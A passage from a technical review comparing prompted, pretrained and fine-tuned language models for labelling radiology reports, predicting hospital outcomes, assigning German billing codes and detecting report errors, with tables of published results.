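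| Task | Note the model reads | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will the patient return within 30 days? | Discharge note | Later admissions |
| Will the patient die in hospital? | Admission note | Discharge record |
| How long will the patient stay? (four ranges) | Admission note | Days in hospital |
| How much chronic illness does the patient have? (five ranges of a standard score) | Admission note | Billing codes |
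| Will the insurer refuse to pay? | Admission note | The insurer's decision |

During pretraining, the team repeatedly tested the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Lang1 zero-shot. Accuracy on science and biomedical comprehension questions rose as the models saw more text, but AUROC on the five hospital tasks stayed near or below chance (50%) throughout. The team read Lang1's answers from the probabilities of the permitted options, so an untrained classification head can't explain these scores, as it could for untuned GatorTron.

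To check whether the models simply lacked instruction tuning, Jiang and colleagues also tuned Lang1 on OASST2, a public collection of conversations with an assistant, but the clinical scores did not improve. This check is limited because open-ended conversations give a model less practice at choosing from a list than a collection such as FLAN does.

Fine-tuning made a large difference. These are average AUROCs over the five tasks:

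| Model | Weights | Fine-tuned on the tasks? | Average AUROC | Range over the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1-1B | 1 billion | yes | 85.2% | 76.7–95.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama | 70 billion | yes | 80.5% | 70.4–91.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | no | 72.5% | 60.4–94.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | yes | 72.4% | 64.4–78.8% |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | no | 59.5% | 49.4–69.8% |

GPT-4o's score probably understates its ability. The team had no access to its probabilities, so they asked each question ten times and counted the answers. If a model answers "no" all ten times for most patients, those patients tie, and ties earn little credit in AUROC. GPT-4o scored at most 69.8% on any task, including mortality, where DeepSeek R1 scored 94.2%. It seems unlikely that GPT-4o is that much worse at identifying which patients are close to death.

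### Reading a label and predicting an outcome

Lang1's zero-shot failure is weak evidence about report labelling, because the notes do not contain the answers to most of the questions it was asked. When a report states "No pneumothorax", the label is in the text, and a model that understands the sentence can assign it. But a discharge note does not show whether the patient will be readmitted within 30 days, because that has not happened yet, and it may leave out things that affect readmission, such as who looks after the patient at home. Whether an insurer refuses to pay depends partly on the insurer's rules.

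A model can't recover this kind of information just by reading more skilfully. It has to learn from past cases which notes tend to precede which outcomes, and fine-tuning supplies those cases. The difference between the two kinds of task shows in GPT-4o's results. Zero-shot GPT-4o was not far above chance on the hospital tasks, but it was among the best labellers in the Bonn team's test on chest X-ray reports.

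Of the five tasks, the chronic illness score is the closest to report labelling, because an admission note usually lists a patient's long-standing conditions. But the correct answer came from billing codes, which may not match the note, and the model had to convert a list of diseases into a score. DeepSeek R1 scored at most 71.1% on this task.

Mortality was the exception. DeepSeek R1 reached a zero-shot AUROC of 94.2%, 1.7 percentage points below fine-tuned Lang1-1B. Without mortality, DeepSeek R1's average falls to 67.1% and Lang1-1B's to 82.5%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that medical papers and case reports on the internet describe the signs of a dying patient well enough for a general-purpose model to learn them. If so, a model can sometimes predict an outcome without task training, provided its pretraining text links the outcome to its signs. Lang1 was pretrained on 80 billion clinical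 tokens, including far more hospital notes than most models, but its zero-shot performance stayed near chance. Pretraining on public text therefore improved a large general-purpose model's zero-shot performance more than clinical text improved a small clinical model's.

### Medical generative models and the models they came from

A better test of the first benefit compares each medical model with the general model it was built from, using questions whose answers are in the text. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) ran this test on ten medical generative models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Most of the models had been trained on biomedical papers, medical exam questions or medical conversations.

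Eight of their datasets use clinical notes. In four of these, the task is to decide whether a note shows that the patient has asthma, coronary artery disease, diabetes or obesity, which is very close to report labelling. The others cover inference, abbreviations and general questions about a patient's record. The team used a set of labelled examples to choose the best of 11 prompt formats separately for each model. They counted a win only if the difference was statistically significant.

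| Use of the models | Pairs of model and dataset | Medical model better | No significant difference | General model better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 75 | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Three examples in the prompt | 30 | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Fine-tuned on each dataset | 75 | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

Without fine-tuning, the medical models did worse than the general-purpose models more often than they did better. The row for three examples covers only three datasets because the notes in the other five were too long for several to fit in a prompt.

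Two models account for most of the zero-shot wins. Clinical-Camel-70B beat its base model on seven of the eight datasets, and Med42-v1-70B did so on six. Both are built on Llama-2-70B, which had no instruction tuning, and their medical training included questions and conversations. With three examples in the prompt, which show any model what an answer looks like, Clinical-Camel beat its base model on none of the three datasets and lost on two. Much of its zero-shot advantage therefore probably came from having learned how to answer. Med42-v1 still won on two of the three, so it may have learned more than that.

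BioMedGPT-LM-7B, by contrast, did worse than the model it was built from. Its developers started with the chat version of Llama 2 and continued pretraining on biomedical papers. Zero-shot, it scored below the chat model on all eight datasets, often because it refused to answer or wrote irrelevant text. When Jeong and colleagues restricted both models to the permitted letters, BioMedGPT did better on four datasets and worse on three. Pretraining on papers seems to have damaged its ability to follow instructions much more than its ability to understand notes. Jeong and colleagues add that its developers gave little guidance on how to prompt it, which may explain some of the failures. Mmed-Llama fits the same pattern, since its zero-shot scores on chest X-ray reports were poor but largely recovered when it was given three examples.

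Other comparisons differ on how common such damage is. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) reports that medical fine-tuning generally improved accuracy, text generation and instruction following. Its tests mainly used exam questions and biomedical text, so they are less relevant to clinical reports than Jeong and colleagues' tests on notes. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025), by contrast, found that general-purpose small models tended to beat medical ones on several tasks, especially question answering.

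Similar evidence exists for another product of general training, the tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. One family of models improved and three got worse, possibly because the medical training eroded what they had learned earlier.

How a study chooses its prompts can decide its result. When Jeong and colleagues chose the prompt to suit only the medical model and ignored statistical uncertainty, the medical model's zero-shot win rate on clinical notes rose from 28% to 60%. Good and bad prompts sometimes differed only in the symbols around the word "Question". They also reviewed the evaluations of seven earlier medical language models and found that none included a test of statistical significance.

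The most direct evidence on report labelling comes from Schiavone and colleagues' chest X-ray tests, which included two sizes of Gemma and their medical versions, MedGemma. The average scores of the medical and general versions never differed by more than 0.05, and on MIMIC-CXR the smaller medical model did worse zero-shot than its general counterpart. A department could reasonably choose between them without considering medical pretraining.

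### Does it improve fine-tuning?

Jeong and colleagues also found little benefit from medical pretraining after fine-tuning. On clinical notes, the medical and general models did not differ significantly in 90.7% of comparisons. On exam questions and questions about papers, the medical models won 53.8% of comparisons and lost none, but the average gain was only 1.6 percentage points. *DocTalk* (2026) found that the same fine-tuning on medical questions improved a medical model and a general one by similar amounts. A score for overlap with the reference answers rose by 0.19 for the medical Llama-3-Med42-8B and by 0.17 for the general Llama-3-8B.

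Most of the models in Jeong and colleagues' study were trained on papers and exam questions, which differ greatly from clinical notes. The benefit was much larger for Lang1, which was trained on notes. With 100 labelled notes for predicting readmission, Lang1-1B beat Bio-Medical-Llama-3.2-1B, a Llama model with further biomedical pretraining, by 17.9 percentage points of AUROC. Lang1 stayed ahead at every training size up to 362,259 notes, but its lead was largest with 100.

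Some of Lang1-1B's lead over Llama 3.2 1B may have little to do with clinical text. Fine-tuned Llama, which had seen 9 trillion tokens in pretraining, trailed Lang1-1B by an average of 12.8 points over the five tasks. With the full set of readmission labels, a copy of Lang1-1B that had started from random weights trailed it by only 4.71 points. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first covers all five tasks and the second only readmission. Still, it is more likely that the fine-tuning settings suited Llama badly than that its general pretraining was worse than none, so better tuning would probably have narrowed the gap.

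The idea that clinical pretraining saves labels is older than Lang1. Lehman, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?*, compared 12 models on three tasks. These were inference on clinical notes (MedNLI), finding the answers to questions in radiology reports, and finding follow-up instructions in discharge summaries. To isolate the effect of the text, they trained several versions of T5, a general language model, at the same size:

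| Model with 220 million weights, after fine-tuning | MedNLI, accuracy | Radiology questions, F1 | Follow-up instructions, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, general text only | 0.818 | 0.662 | 0.594 |
| The same model, further pretrained on clinical notes | 0.852 | 0.689 | 0.605 |
| T5 trained from scratch on clinical notes | 0.855 | 0.710 | 0.652 |

The gap between clinical and general models was clearest on the second and third tasks. It was largest with 5% or 10% of the training data and shrank with more. The fine-tuned clinical models also beat prompted GPT-3, the largest model in the study, except on radiology questions when the clinical models had only 49 labelled question-answer pairs.

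The notes for all three tasks and for pretraining the clinical T5 models came from the MIMIC collections. The results are therefore stronger evidence for pretraining on text from the same hospital than for using a clinical model that a department downloads from elsewhere.

Lehman and colleagues also found that a model can do better on a medical exam but worse at reading clinical notes, so a high exam score is a poor reason to choose a labeller. PubMedGPT, a model trained on biomedical papers and later renamed BioMedLM, scored 10 points higher than GatorTron on the US medical licensing exam. After fine-tuning, GatorTron scored higher on both MedNLI (0.883 against 0.870) and radiology questions (0.759 against 0.698), with about an eighth as many weights.

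RadBERT, released in 2022, applied the same idea to radiology. It is a family of encoders further pretrained on up to 4.42 million reports from US veterans' hospitals, and is unrelated to the German encoder of the same name. In classifying single sentences from chest X-ray reports as normal or abnormal, the version built on BERT had an F1 of 0.911 with 125 training sentences, compared with 0.896 for BERT itself. With all 12,458 sentences, both scored about 0.95. The benefit was larger on the harder task of assigning lung cancer screening categories to whole reports, where further pretraining raised F1 from 0.687 to 0.783 with roughly 1,000 training reports.

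In *RaLEs*, a broader comparison from 2023, Zambrano Chaves, Bhaskhar and colleagues found smaller differences. They fine-tuned 16 encoders on radiology tasks, mostly extracting findings, body parts and the relations between them. Encoders with clinical or radiology pretraining scored on average 1.5 percentage points higher than general ones and 0.5 points higher than those trained on biomedical papers. None of the differences between these groups was statistically significant, whether the encoders had 1%, 10% or all of the training labels.

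A better pretraining method helped about as much as pretraining on medical text. The original BERT averaged 81.8, while DeBERTa-v3, a general encoder with a newer design, averaged 83.0. Of the models pretrained on medical text, GatorTron averaged 83.4 and the better of two RadBERT models averaged 83.2.

### Pretraining on a hospital's own reports

If the pretraining text should resemble the reports, a hospital could use its own archive without labelling it. Agarwal, Wood and colleagues at King's College London tested this on brain MRI reports in *Impact of hospital-specific domain adaptation on BERT-based models to classify neuroradiology reports* (2025). They continued pretraining eight published encoders on 194,467 unlabelled reports from two London hospital trusts, King's College Hospital and Guy's and St Thomas'.

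They then fine-tuned every encoder, with and without the extra pretraining, on labelled reports from King's. One task was to classify reports as normal or abnormal, with 2,179 labelled reports for training and validation. The other was to mark seven kinds of abnormality as present or absent, with only 547 reports. The table gives balanced accuracy at King's for five of the encoders, with and without the extra pretraining.

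| Encoder | Pretraining before the study | Normal or abnormal: before → after | Average of seven findings: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | General text | 94.5% → 97.0% | 78.6% → 90.7% |
| RoBERTa | General text | 94.5% → 97.0% | 82.0% → 89.2% |
| BioBERT | BERT plus biomedical papers | 95.9% → 97.1% | 87.5% → 90.1% |
| RadBERT (San Diego) | RoBERTa plus 4.42 million US radiology reports | 96.3% → 97.1% | 86.2% → 89.0% |
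| RadBERT (Stanford) | BioBERT plus 4.05 million radiology reports | 95.2% → 97.1% | 81.2% → 88.9% |

Before the extra pretraining, the medical encoders mostly outperformed the general ones, especially with few labels. Afterwards, the general encoders had caught up, and the eight encoders no longer differed significantly on the first task. A hospital that pretrains on its own archive can apparently start from any of them.

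Downloading a model already pretrained on radiology reports does not reliably improve labelling. Stanford's RadBERT scored lower than BioBERT on the seven findings, even though it is BioBERT further pretrained on about 4 million radiology reports. Chance may explain part of this, because the test set had only 137 reports, of which about nine had a vascular abnormality and five an acute stroke. Labelling one more stroke report correctly would raise balanced accuracy for stroke by 10 percentage points.

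For rarer findings, fine-tuning alone could leave an encoder close to chance. After fine-tuning on the 547 reports, BERT's balanced accuracy for vascular abnormalities was 55.9%, where chance is 50%. With the extra pretraining it reached 77.6%, which is still poor.

On the normal-or-abnormal task, the extra pretraining raised the fine-tuned encoders' average balanced accuracy by 1.7 points at King's. On 283 reports from Guy's and St Thomas', it raised the average by 3.8 points, from 91.8% to 95.5%, removing almost half of the error. Before the extra pretraining, the encoders' average there was slightly below the 92.3% scored by a model that had no pretraining and only counted the words in each report.

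The benefit may not be specific to a hospital, despite the study's title. Pretraining on King's reports alone raised the average score at Guy's and St Thomas' by 3.2 points. Adding reports from Guy's and St Thomas' raised it by only another 0.6 points, which was not quite statistically significant. Both trusts are specialist centres in the same city, and all the reports describe brain MRIs, so having similar examinations probably mattered more than the hospital's reporting style.

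The relevance of the pretraining reports mattered far more than their number. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a line to their results and estimated that about 5,600 King's reports helped as much as the 4.42 million used to pretrain the San Diego RadBERT when the models were tested at King's. For tests at Guy's and St Thomas', the estimate was about 12,300. Even 1,000 unlabelled reports appeared to help.

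The gains were larger at Essen University Hospital in Germany, where the task was to find the words in a brain CT report that answer a question. According to *Information extraction from weakly structured radiological reports with natural language queries*, a general encoder had an F1 of 36% after fine-tuning, and one further pretrained on medical web articles had 46%. Pretraining on 857,783 of the hospital's own reports raised both to about 83%.

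An Essen encoder trained only on radiology reports reached just 70%, although it was the best at predicting hidden words in them. It was smaller than the others, which may partly explain the result, but the result also suggests that encoders learn something from general text that they cannot learn from reports, perhaps because reports are so repetitive.

Prompting a large model achieves most of the same accuracy without either kind of training. Agarwal and colleagues gave Llama-3.0-70B written criteria and six labelled examples. It scored 97.1% at King's and 94.0% at Guy's and St Thomas', while the adapted encoders averaged 97.0% and 95.5%. The difference at Guy's and St Thomas' is about four reports out of 283. However, Llama needed eight high-end graphics cards, and each encoder ran on one.

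### What does it cost?

Continuing the pretraining of an existing encoder takes little compute. At King's it took a median of 33 hours on one graphics card. Pretraining Lang1-1B from scratch took about 30 days on 64 much larger cards and cost roughly $180,000.

A small clinical model can recover its pretraining cost by being cheaper to run, but only if it processes a great deal of text. Lehman and colleagues compared a clinical T5 model with a general one that was about four times as large and performed similarly. They estimated that the clinical model would have to process about 40 billion tokens to recover its pretraining cost. A large health system in Florida produces about 15 billion tokens of notes a year, so a model that processed each note once would reach that total in under three years. A radiology department produces far less text. The Essen archive contains 227 million tokens from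 22 years of CT and MRI reports, so labelling all of it once would cover less than 1% of the 40 billion.

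## Which labels still defeat strong models without adaptation?

Strong prompted models still fail on labels whose meaning exists only in one hospital's habits or one team's annotation guide. They do much better when the report states the answer or when common medical knowledge supplies the definition, which is why they score close to the ceiling on common chest findings. Three invented examples show the difference:

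| Where the definition is | Report text | Correct label | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the report | "No pneumothorax" | Pneumothorax: negative | To understand the sentence |
| In common medical knowledge | "Lowest T-score −2.7" (a measure of bone density) | Osteoporosis: positive | The usual threshold of −2.5 |
| Only in local practice | "Likely pneumonia" | Positive under one annotation guide, uncertain under another | The guide, or reports labelled under it |

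No reader, however skilled, could determine the third label from the sentence alone. The main exception to the pattern is detecting errors in reports, where models have missed mistakes that any radiologist would recognise.

### Billing codes at a German hospital

The GOÄ, Germany's fee schedule for private patients, gives each medical service a code. For *Comparison of proprietary and fine-tuned large language models for multi-label classification*, a team at University Hospital Essen collected 499,601 radiology reports and the nearly 1.8 million codes staff had assigned to them. They fine-tuned five copies of MediPhi-Instruct, a medical model with 4 billion weights, and accepted a code if at least three predicted it. They then compared this ensemble with ten prompted models on 500 reports not used in its training.

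The scores are micro-F1:

| Model | 500 real reports | 350 reports cleared of surcharge rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, zero-shot | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5, with code definitions and two examples | 58% | 89.5% |
| Fine-tuned ensemble | 70% | 74% |

The first two rows show how much a better prompt improved GPT-5's results on the same reports. GPT-5 could presumably identify a report as describing a chest X-ray, but it could not give the hospital's billing numbers for one. Ultrasound was a partial exception, with a zero-shot F1 of 53% on the real reports, so GPT-5 had apparently learned some of the published schedule. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B scored zero overall.

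The team calls the second condition "few-shot", which is misleading because the prompt contained the official definitions of the fee schedule codes as well as two examples. The examples covered only a chest X-ray and a combined chest and rib X-ray, yet GPT-5 reached 81% on the CT reports in the cleaned set, so much of that result must have come from the definitions. The examples may still have helped a lot with X-rays, the most common type of report. A run with the definitions and no examples would have separated the two effects, but the team does not report one.

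The second column gives results with most of the local rules removed. The team dropped 150 reports in which the hospital's own surcharge rules dominated the billing. They also deleted 163 surcharge codes from the reference answers because the codes had no connection to the report text. With the same prompt, GPT-5's score rose from 58% to 89.5%. Without the code definitions, it scored only 7% even on the cleaned reports, so missing definitions and missing local rules had each lowered its score. The 31-point gain is only a rough measure of the effect of the local rules, because the cleaning also removed most of the MRI reports.

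The fine-tuned ensemble's lead on the real reports suggests that it had learned some of the hospital's habits from past bills. A general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same data, also scored 70%, so medical pretraining does not explain the lead.

The ensemble's defeat on the cleaned reports is less informative than it looks. The ensemble found 87% of the remaining codes, but only 65% of its predictions were correct. It had learned to add surcharges, which had been removed from the reference answers. The paper does not mention removing them from the ensemble's predictions as well. If they were left in, the ensemble lost points for following local practice.

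F1 also doesn't measure how often a model gets every code in a case right, and two prompted models beat the fine-tuned ensemble on this. On the real reports, GPT-5 with the longer prompt got every code right in 40% of cases and Kimi K2, an open model, in 44%, compared with 36% for the ensemble. A billing office that wants finished invoices might therefore prefer a prompted model, although the ensemble missed fewer codes.

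The next experiment is to write the surcharge rules into the prompt. The people who apply the rules could presumably explain many of them, and GPT-5 might then catch up without any training. This would not work for a surcharge that depends on information missing from the report.

Written guidance can be enough for some labels. In *Large-Scale Multi-Cancer Detection by Learning Segmentation from Reports*, Qwen3, an open model with 30 billion parameters, identified which organs contained tumours from each report with 98.3% accuracy and an F1 of 95.8%. The model had no task training, but radiologists and computer scientists had repeatedly revised the prompt after studying its errors.

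### Uncertain findings

Many studies reduce the labels to yes or no, which leaves out the hardest answer, "uncertain". Fytas, Breger and colleagues (2024) kept it as a separate answer in *Can Rule-Based Insights Enhance LLMs for Radiology Report Classification?*. On the 687 MIMIC-CXR reports that Smit and colleagues had used, GPT-4 Turbo's zero-shot F1 was 0.85 for positive findings and 0.83 for negative ones, but 0.58 for uncertain ones. For uncertain atelectasis it was 0.41.

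The "uncertain" label is difficult partly because annotation guides define it differently. The MIMIC-CXR guidelines count "likely representing pneumonia" as positive, while those for RadGraph, another collection of annotated radiology reports, count any degree of doubt as uncertain. A model given neither guide has no basis for applying one definition over the other. Even the MIMIC-CXR annotators were inconsistent about phrases such as "minimal if any pleural effusion", so no labeller could match them perfectly.

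The difference between a negative finding and one that the report never mentions is also a convention, and every model in the study except GPT-4 Turbo had trouble with it. A second prompt showed each model where a rule-based labeller agreed or disagreed with its answers. This raised Claude 3 Sonnet's F1 for negative findings from 0.53 to 0.86. It did not improve results for uncertain findings, where Claude stayed at about 0.54 and GPT-4 Turbo slipped from 0.58 to 0.56. The rule-based labeller itself scored only 0.53 on uncertain findings, so its labels gave the models little useful information.

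Kreutzer and colleagues gave GPT-4o an outline of the definition. Their prompt asked for "uncertain" when a report expressed doubt, and listed typical words such as "possibly" and "suspected" with German translations. GPT-4o still missed many of the reports in which a person found an uncertain label:

| Body part | Aachen: detected / reports with an uncertain label | Cologne: detected / reports with an uncertain label |
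|---|---|---|
| Clavicle | 2 / 9 | 10 / 16 |
| Elbow | 48 / 78 | 26 / 49 |
| Thumb | 21 / 38 | 40 / 48 |

Altogether it missed 91 of 238, or 38%, which its overall accuracy of over 98% barely reflects.

A short list of hedging words cannot cover all the ways radiologists express uncertainty. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) lists 42 hedging phrases that each occurred more than ten times in a single dataset. It leaves out "difficult to assess", for example, because that phrase has more to do with the limits of the image than with doubt about a finding. Human readers also interpret hedging phrases inconsistently, according to *Data-Efficient Language Model for Assessing Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostic Certainty From Radiology Reports*.

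Training on labelled reports can teach a model how one team chooses between labels. The labeller in *Automated Extraction of Postoperative Cancer Recurrence and Metastasis* sorts CT reports into negative, uncertain and positive. It agreed with the clinicians' final labels on 97.3% of reports for recurrence and 95.0% for metastasis. The clinicians agreed with their own earlier labels about as often, at 96.9% and 93.8%. These figures combine all three labels, so the labeller could still be less accurate on uncertain reports.

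### Rare findings

Rarity should matter less to a prompted model than to a fine-tuned one, which has to learn each finding from examples. In the 2024 study by Fytas and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo did well on some infrequent findings and badly on others:

| Finding | Zero-shot F1 for positive mentions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.92 | 0.90–0.94 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.89 | 0.80–0.96 |
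| Fracture | 0.83 | 0.74–0.91 |
| Lung lesion | 0.71 | 0.62–0.79 |
| Pleural other | 0.57 | 0.42–0.69 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.54 | 0.42–0.65 |

The wide intervals suggest that every finding except pleural effusion had few positive reports, but unclear definitions seem to have lowered scores more than rarity did. GPT-4 Turbo labelled pneumothorax and fracture, which are ordinary medical terms, fairly well. The three lowest scores were for categories whose boundaries depend on the CheXpert labelling scheme. For example, CheXpert uses "lung lesion" for masses, nodular opacities and carcinomas, and "pleural other" as a leftover category.

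Rare labels can also fail without anyone noticing. The Essen team chose micro-averaged scores because routine codes make up most of the billing work, but these scores barely reflect performance on rare codes. The team recommends human checking because performance on these codes was lower.

### Comparison with earlier scans

Labels for change over time need a rule for how much change counts. They also require the model to separate what the radiologist sees now from what was there before. In *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models*, human readers classified the response to cancer treatment correctly in 86.0% of cases and the best model in 78.3%. The published results for two of the categories are further apart:

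| Category | Humans | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Progression | 96.7% | 77.4% |
| Stable disease | 74.1% | 58.6% |

The 77.4% is probably the share of "progression" labels that were correct, not the share of progressions that the model found, because it nearly matches the best model precision for progression, 77.5%. When a model answered "no progression", it was right more than 98% of the time. The models therefore seem to have applied the "progression" label too readily and rarely missed a real progression. The best performers were open models with up to 120 billion weights, so stronger commercial models might do better.

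A written definition removes some of the ambiguity. The prompt in *CheXTemporal* (2026) specifies that "again seen" implies a stable finding and tells the model to consider only statements about the finding in question.

Mismatched labelling schemes can also lower a good labeller's score. *Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* (2026) tests a trained tagger, built for brain MRI, on chest X-ray reports with radiologist-checked change labels. The tagger has a separate category for new findings. It marked 135 findings as new, and the reference standard labelled all of them "worsening", so exact matching would count every one as an error. Under a more lenient comparison, agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.89, though this excludes the 7.4% of reference labels for which the tagger found no matching statement in the report. Most of the remaining errors were cases of worsening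 that the tagger missed.

### Severity grades

Grades are fairly easy to extract when the report states them. *A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis* used a language model to extract how narrowed each segment of the heart's arteries was. Two cardiologists repeated the work on 236 reports, which contained 4,248 segment labels. The model's estimates differed from theirs by an average of about 2.7 percentage points, and 1.6% of its labels fell on the opposite side of the threshold for an obstructed artery from theirs. The 1.6% is a share of all segments, including those with little or no narrowing. Among the obstructed segments, the model missed 2–4%.

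Errors are more common when the model has to work out the grade. In the PET-CT study described earlier, ChatGPT 5 got 18% of cancer stages wrong, although the staging rules are public. Common medical knowledge is evidently not always enough when a label requires several steps of reasoning.

### Finding errors instead of assigning labels

In error detection, as in labelling, a model reads a report and returns a category. But a labeller only has to record what the radiologist wrote, so if the radiologist wrote "left" instead of "right", the correct label is "left". An error detector has to recognise the mistake, which it can do from the text only if another sentence contradicts it or the statement makes no medical sense. Otherwise, someone has to look at the image.

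Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, inserted four kinds of error into 256 radiology reports, one error at a time, to make 1,024 faulty reports. They asked both models zero-shot whether each report contained an error and, if so, which kind. The detection rates below combine the published results for CT, MRI and X-ray.

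| Kind of error | Example | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong location | Lesion moved from the right to the left frontal lobe | 68% | 52% |
| Impossible finding | "Metal calcifications" in the brain | 41% | 31% |
| Contradictory diagnosis | Stable cancer described as progressive | 79% | 67% |
| Inappropriate recommendation | Urgent CT after a normal result | 78% | 66% |
| All | | 66.5% | 54.0% |

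The low rates for impossible findings do not fit the idea that models fail mainly on local definitions, because no hospital needs its own rule about metal calcifications. The prompt may be partly responsible, since the models had to search the whole report for anything wrong, whereas a labelling prompt specifies the finding to look for. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues attribute the failures to a fundamental gap between fluent language and medical reasoning, but results from two models with one unrefined prompt are weak evidence for a limit on language models in general.

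The study also can't show how useful either model would be, because the team tested only reports that contained errors. A model that answered "error" every time would have scored 100%. Some location errors may have been impossible to find, if no other sentence mentioned the correct side.

Results are much better on errors that radiologists made. *RadCoT* describes a six-step prompt that follows the way radiologists check a report. The test set had 900 reports with real errors and 300 without. Across seven models, the prompt raised average F1 from 0.77 to 0.85. Llama 3.3 70B, the weaker model in the zero-shot study, reached 0.89.

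*Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on Chinese reports from a hospital in Kunming. Two senior radiologists checked 95,582 reports without seeing any model's answers and found errors in 4.6% of them. Qwen3 detected 99% of the faulty reports, and 90% of the reports it flagged were faulty. At a second hospital, its balanced accuracy was 0.94.

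Newer models are probably not the main reason for this improvement. The version of Qwen3 dates from July 2025, only three months after GPT-4.1, and beat the more recent GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro in a preliminary test on 10,000 reports. The errors were also different, and included typing mistakes, wrong units and findings missing from the conclusion, all of which a reader could identify from the text. Qwen3 was weakest on contradictions between the findings and the conclusion, with an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.98 for wrong or misspelled words. Wang and colleagues had no separate category for medically impossible findings, so their results do not show whether newer models still miss them.

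The Kunming study does not explain why Qwen3's accuracy was 96% in the preliminary test but 99% on the full set. Even always answering "no error" would have been right about 95% of the time in the preliminary test, if those reports had the usual error rate. The 10,000 reports were randomly selected from the same hospital.

Training still gave a clear advantage in Warr, Anthony and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*. They took reports from Oxford and altered the conclusions so that they no longer matched the findings. The best of the three models they prompted was Llama 3.3 70B:

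| Model | Errors detected | False alarms among correct reports | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 84.6% | 14.2% | 84.0% |
| Encoder with 15 million weights, trained on Oxford reports | 94.7% | 5.8% | 94.4% |

Llama also reached 94.4% balanced accuracy after fine-tuning. The difference in false alarms matters because most reports are correct. If 4.6% of reports contained an error, as in Kunming, about 22% of the prompted model's alarms would be real, compared with 44% of the encoder's. Prompted models were sensitive to trivial changes in wording. Reversing the order of the two permitted answers raised Gemma 3's false-alarm rate from 16% to 71%.

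The same software produced the errors for training and testing, which gave the trained models an advantage they would not have in practice. When Warr and colleagues withheld certain pairs of severity words from training, the small encoder detected between 1.5 and 24.5 percentage points fewer of the errors involving those pairs. The team also found seven test reports that radiologists themselves had later corrected. The best encoder and the prompted Llama each detected four of the seven, and both missed the report in which the radiologist had left out a "no".

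## How many labelled reports does adaptation need, and does it carry over to another hospital?

For common findings, a few hundred labelled reports are usually enough to fine-tune an encoder, and some methods do well with 30 to 50. Labelling that many takes hours or days, so the expert time required is a weak reason not to fine-tune, except for rare findings. But a fine-tuned labeller may be unreliable at a second hospital, where some labellers lost one or two percentage points of accuracy and others lost 18.

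### What training changes in the model

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. For each labelled report, the model outputs a probability *p* that a finding is present. The training software compares *p* with the correct answer *y*, which is 1 for present and 0 for absent:

loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

The lower the probability the model gave to the right answer, the larger the loss. The software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. It usually goes through the training reports several times.

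A typical BERT encoder has about 110 million weights. Thirty-two reports with seven findings each supply only 224 yes-or-no labels, so the model can fit the training reports in many ways without learning the task. The classification head makes the task harder to learn because it starts with random weights.

Some teams freeze the encoder and train only the head. How well this works depends on the head, as Elmarakeby, Trukhanov and colleagues (2023) found using reports on lung cancer patients in *Empirical evaluation of language modeling to ascertain cancer outcomes from clinical text*. With a frozen encoder and a simple head, AUROC for detecting cancer progression was 0.84. Training the encoder as well raised it to 0.94, but a frozen encoder with a larger head, a small neural network, reached 0.95.

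Low-rank adaptation also leaves the original weights alone, but it trains a small correction to them. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. To a matrix *W*, the method adds the product of two much thinner ones:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. *B* could have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training would then adjust only 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many. *B* starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as it did before. A variant called QLoRA also stores the frozen weights at lower precision. *RadAnnotate* (Shetty, Goldman and Filkov, 2026) used QLoRA to fine-tune four copies of a model with 7 billion weights. The method mainly saves memory, and there is no obvious reason it should need far fewer labelled reports.

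Prompt-based training needs fewer labelled reports because it avoids the randomly initialised classification head. In *PromptRad*, Lin, Lo and colleagues (2026) used the fill-in-the-blank procedure, adding the sentence "The radiology report is related to ____" to each report. A finding can have several label words, such as "hcc" and "hepatoma" for liver cancer, and the labeller converts the highest score among them, *z*, into a probability, *p* = σ(*z*). Each finding gets its own probability, so one report can be positive for several findings.

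Training then adjusts the encoder's weights, as in full fine-tuning. Before training, "hcc" probably fits the blank well in any report that discusses liver cancer, including one that rules it out. The model therefore has to learn about negation from the labelled reports, but not which words belong to which finding.

PECertainty, the labeller in *Data-Efficient Language Model for Assessing Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostic Certainty From Radiology Reports*, trains on pairs of reports instead. It sorts CT reports into three categories: embolism definitely present, definitely absent, or probable. The first stage trains an embedding model by contrastive learning, treating reports from the same category as matching pairs. The second trains a classification head to assign categories from the resulting vectors. Pairing produces more training examples from a small sample, since ten reports from each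 category make 435 pairs, 135 of them matching.

### From a few dozen reports to a few thousand

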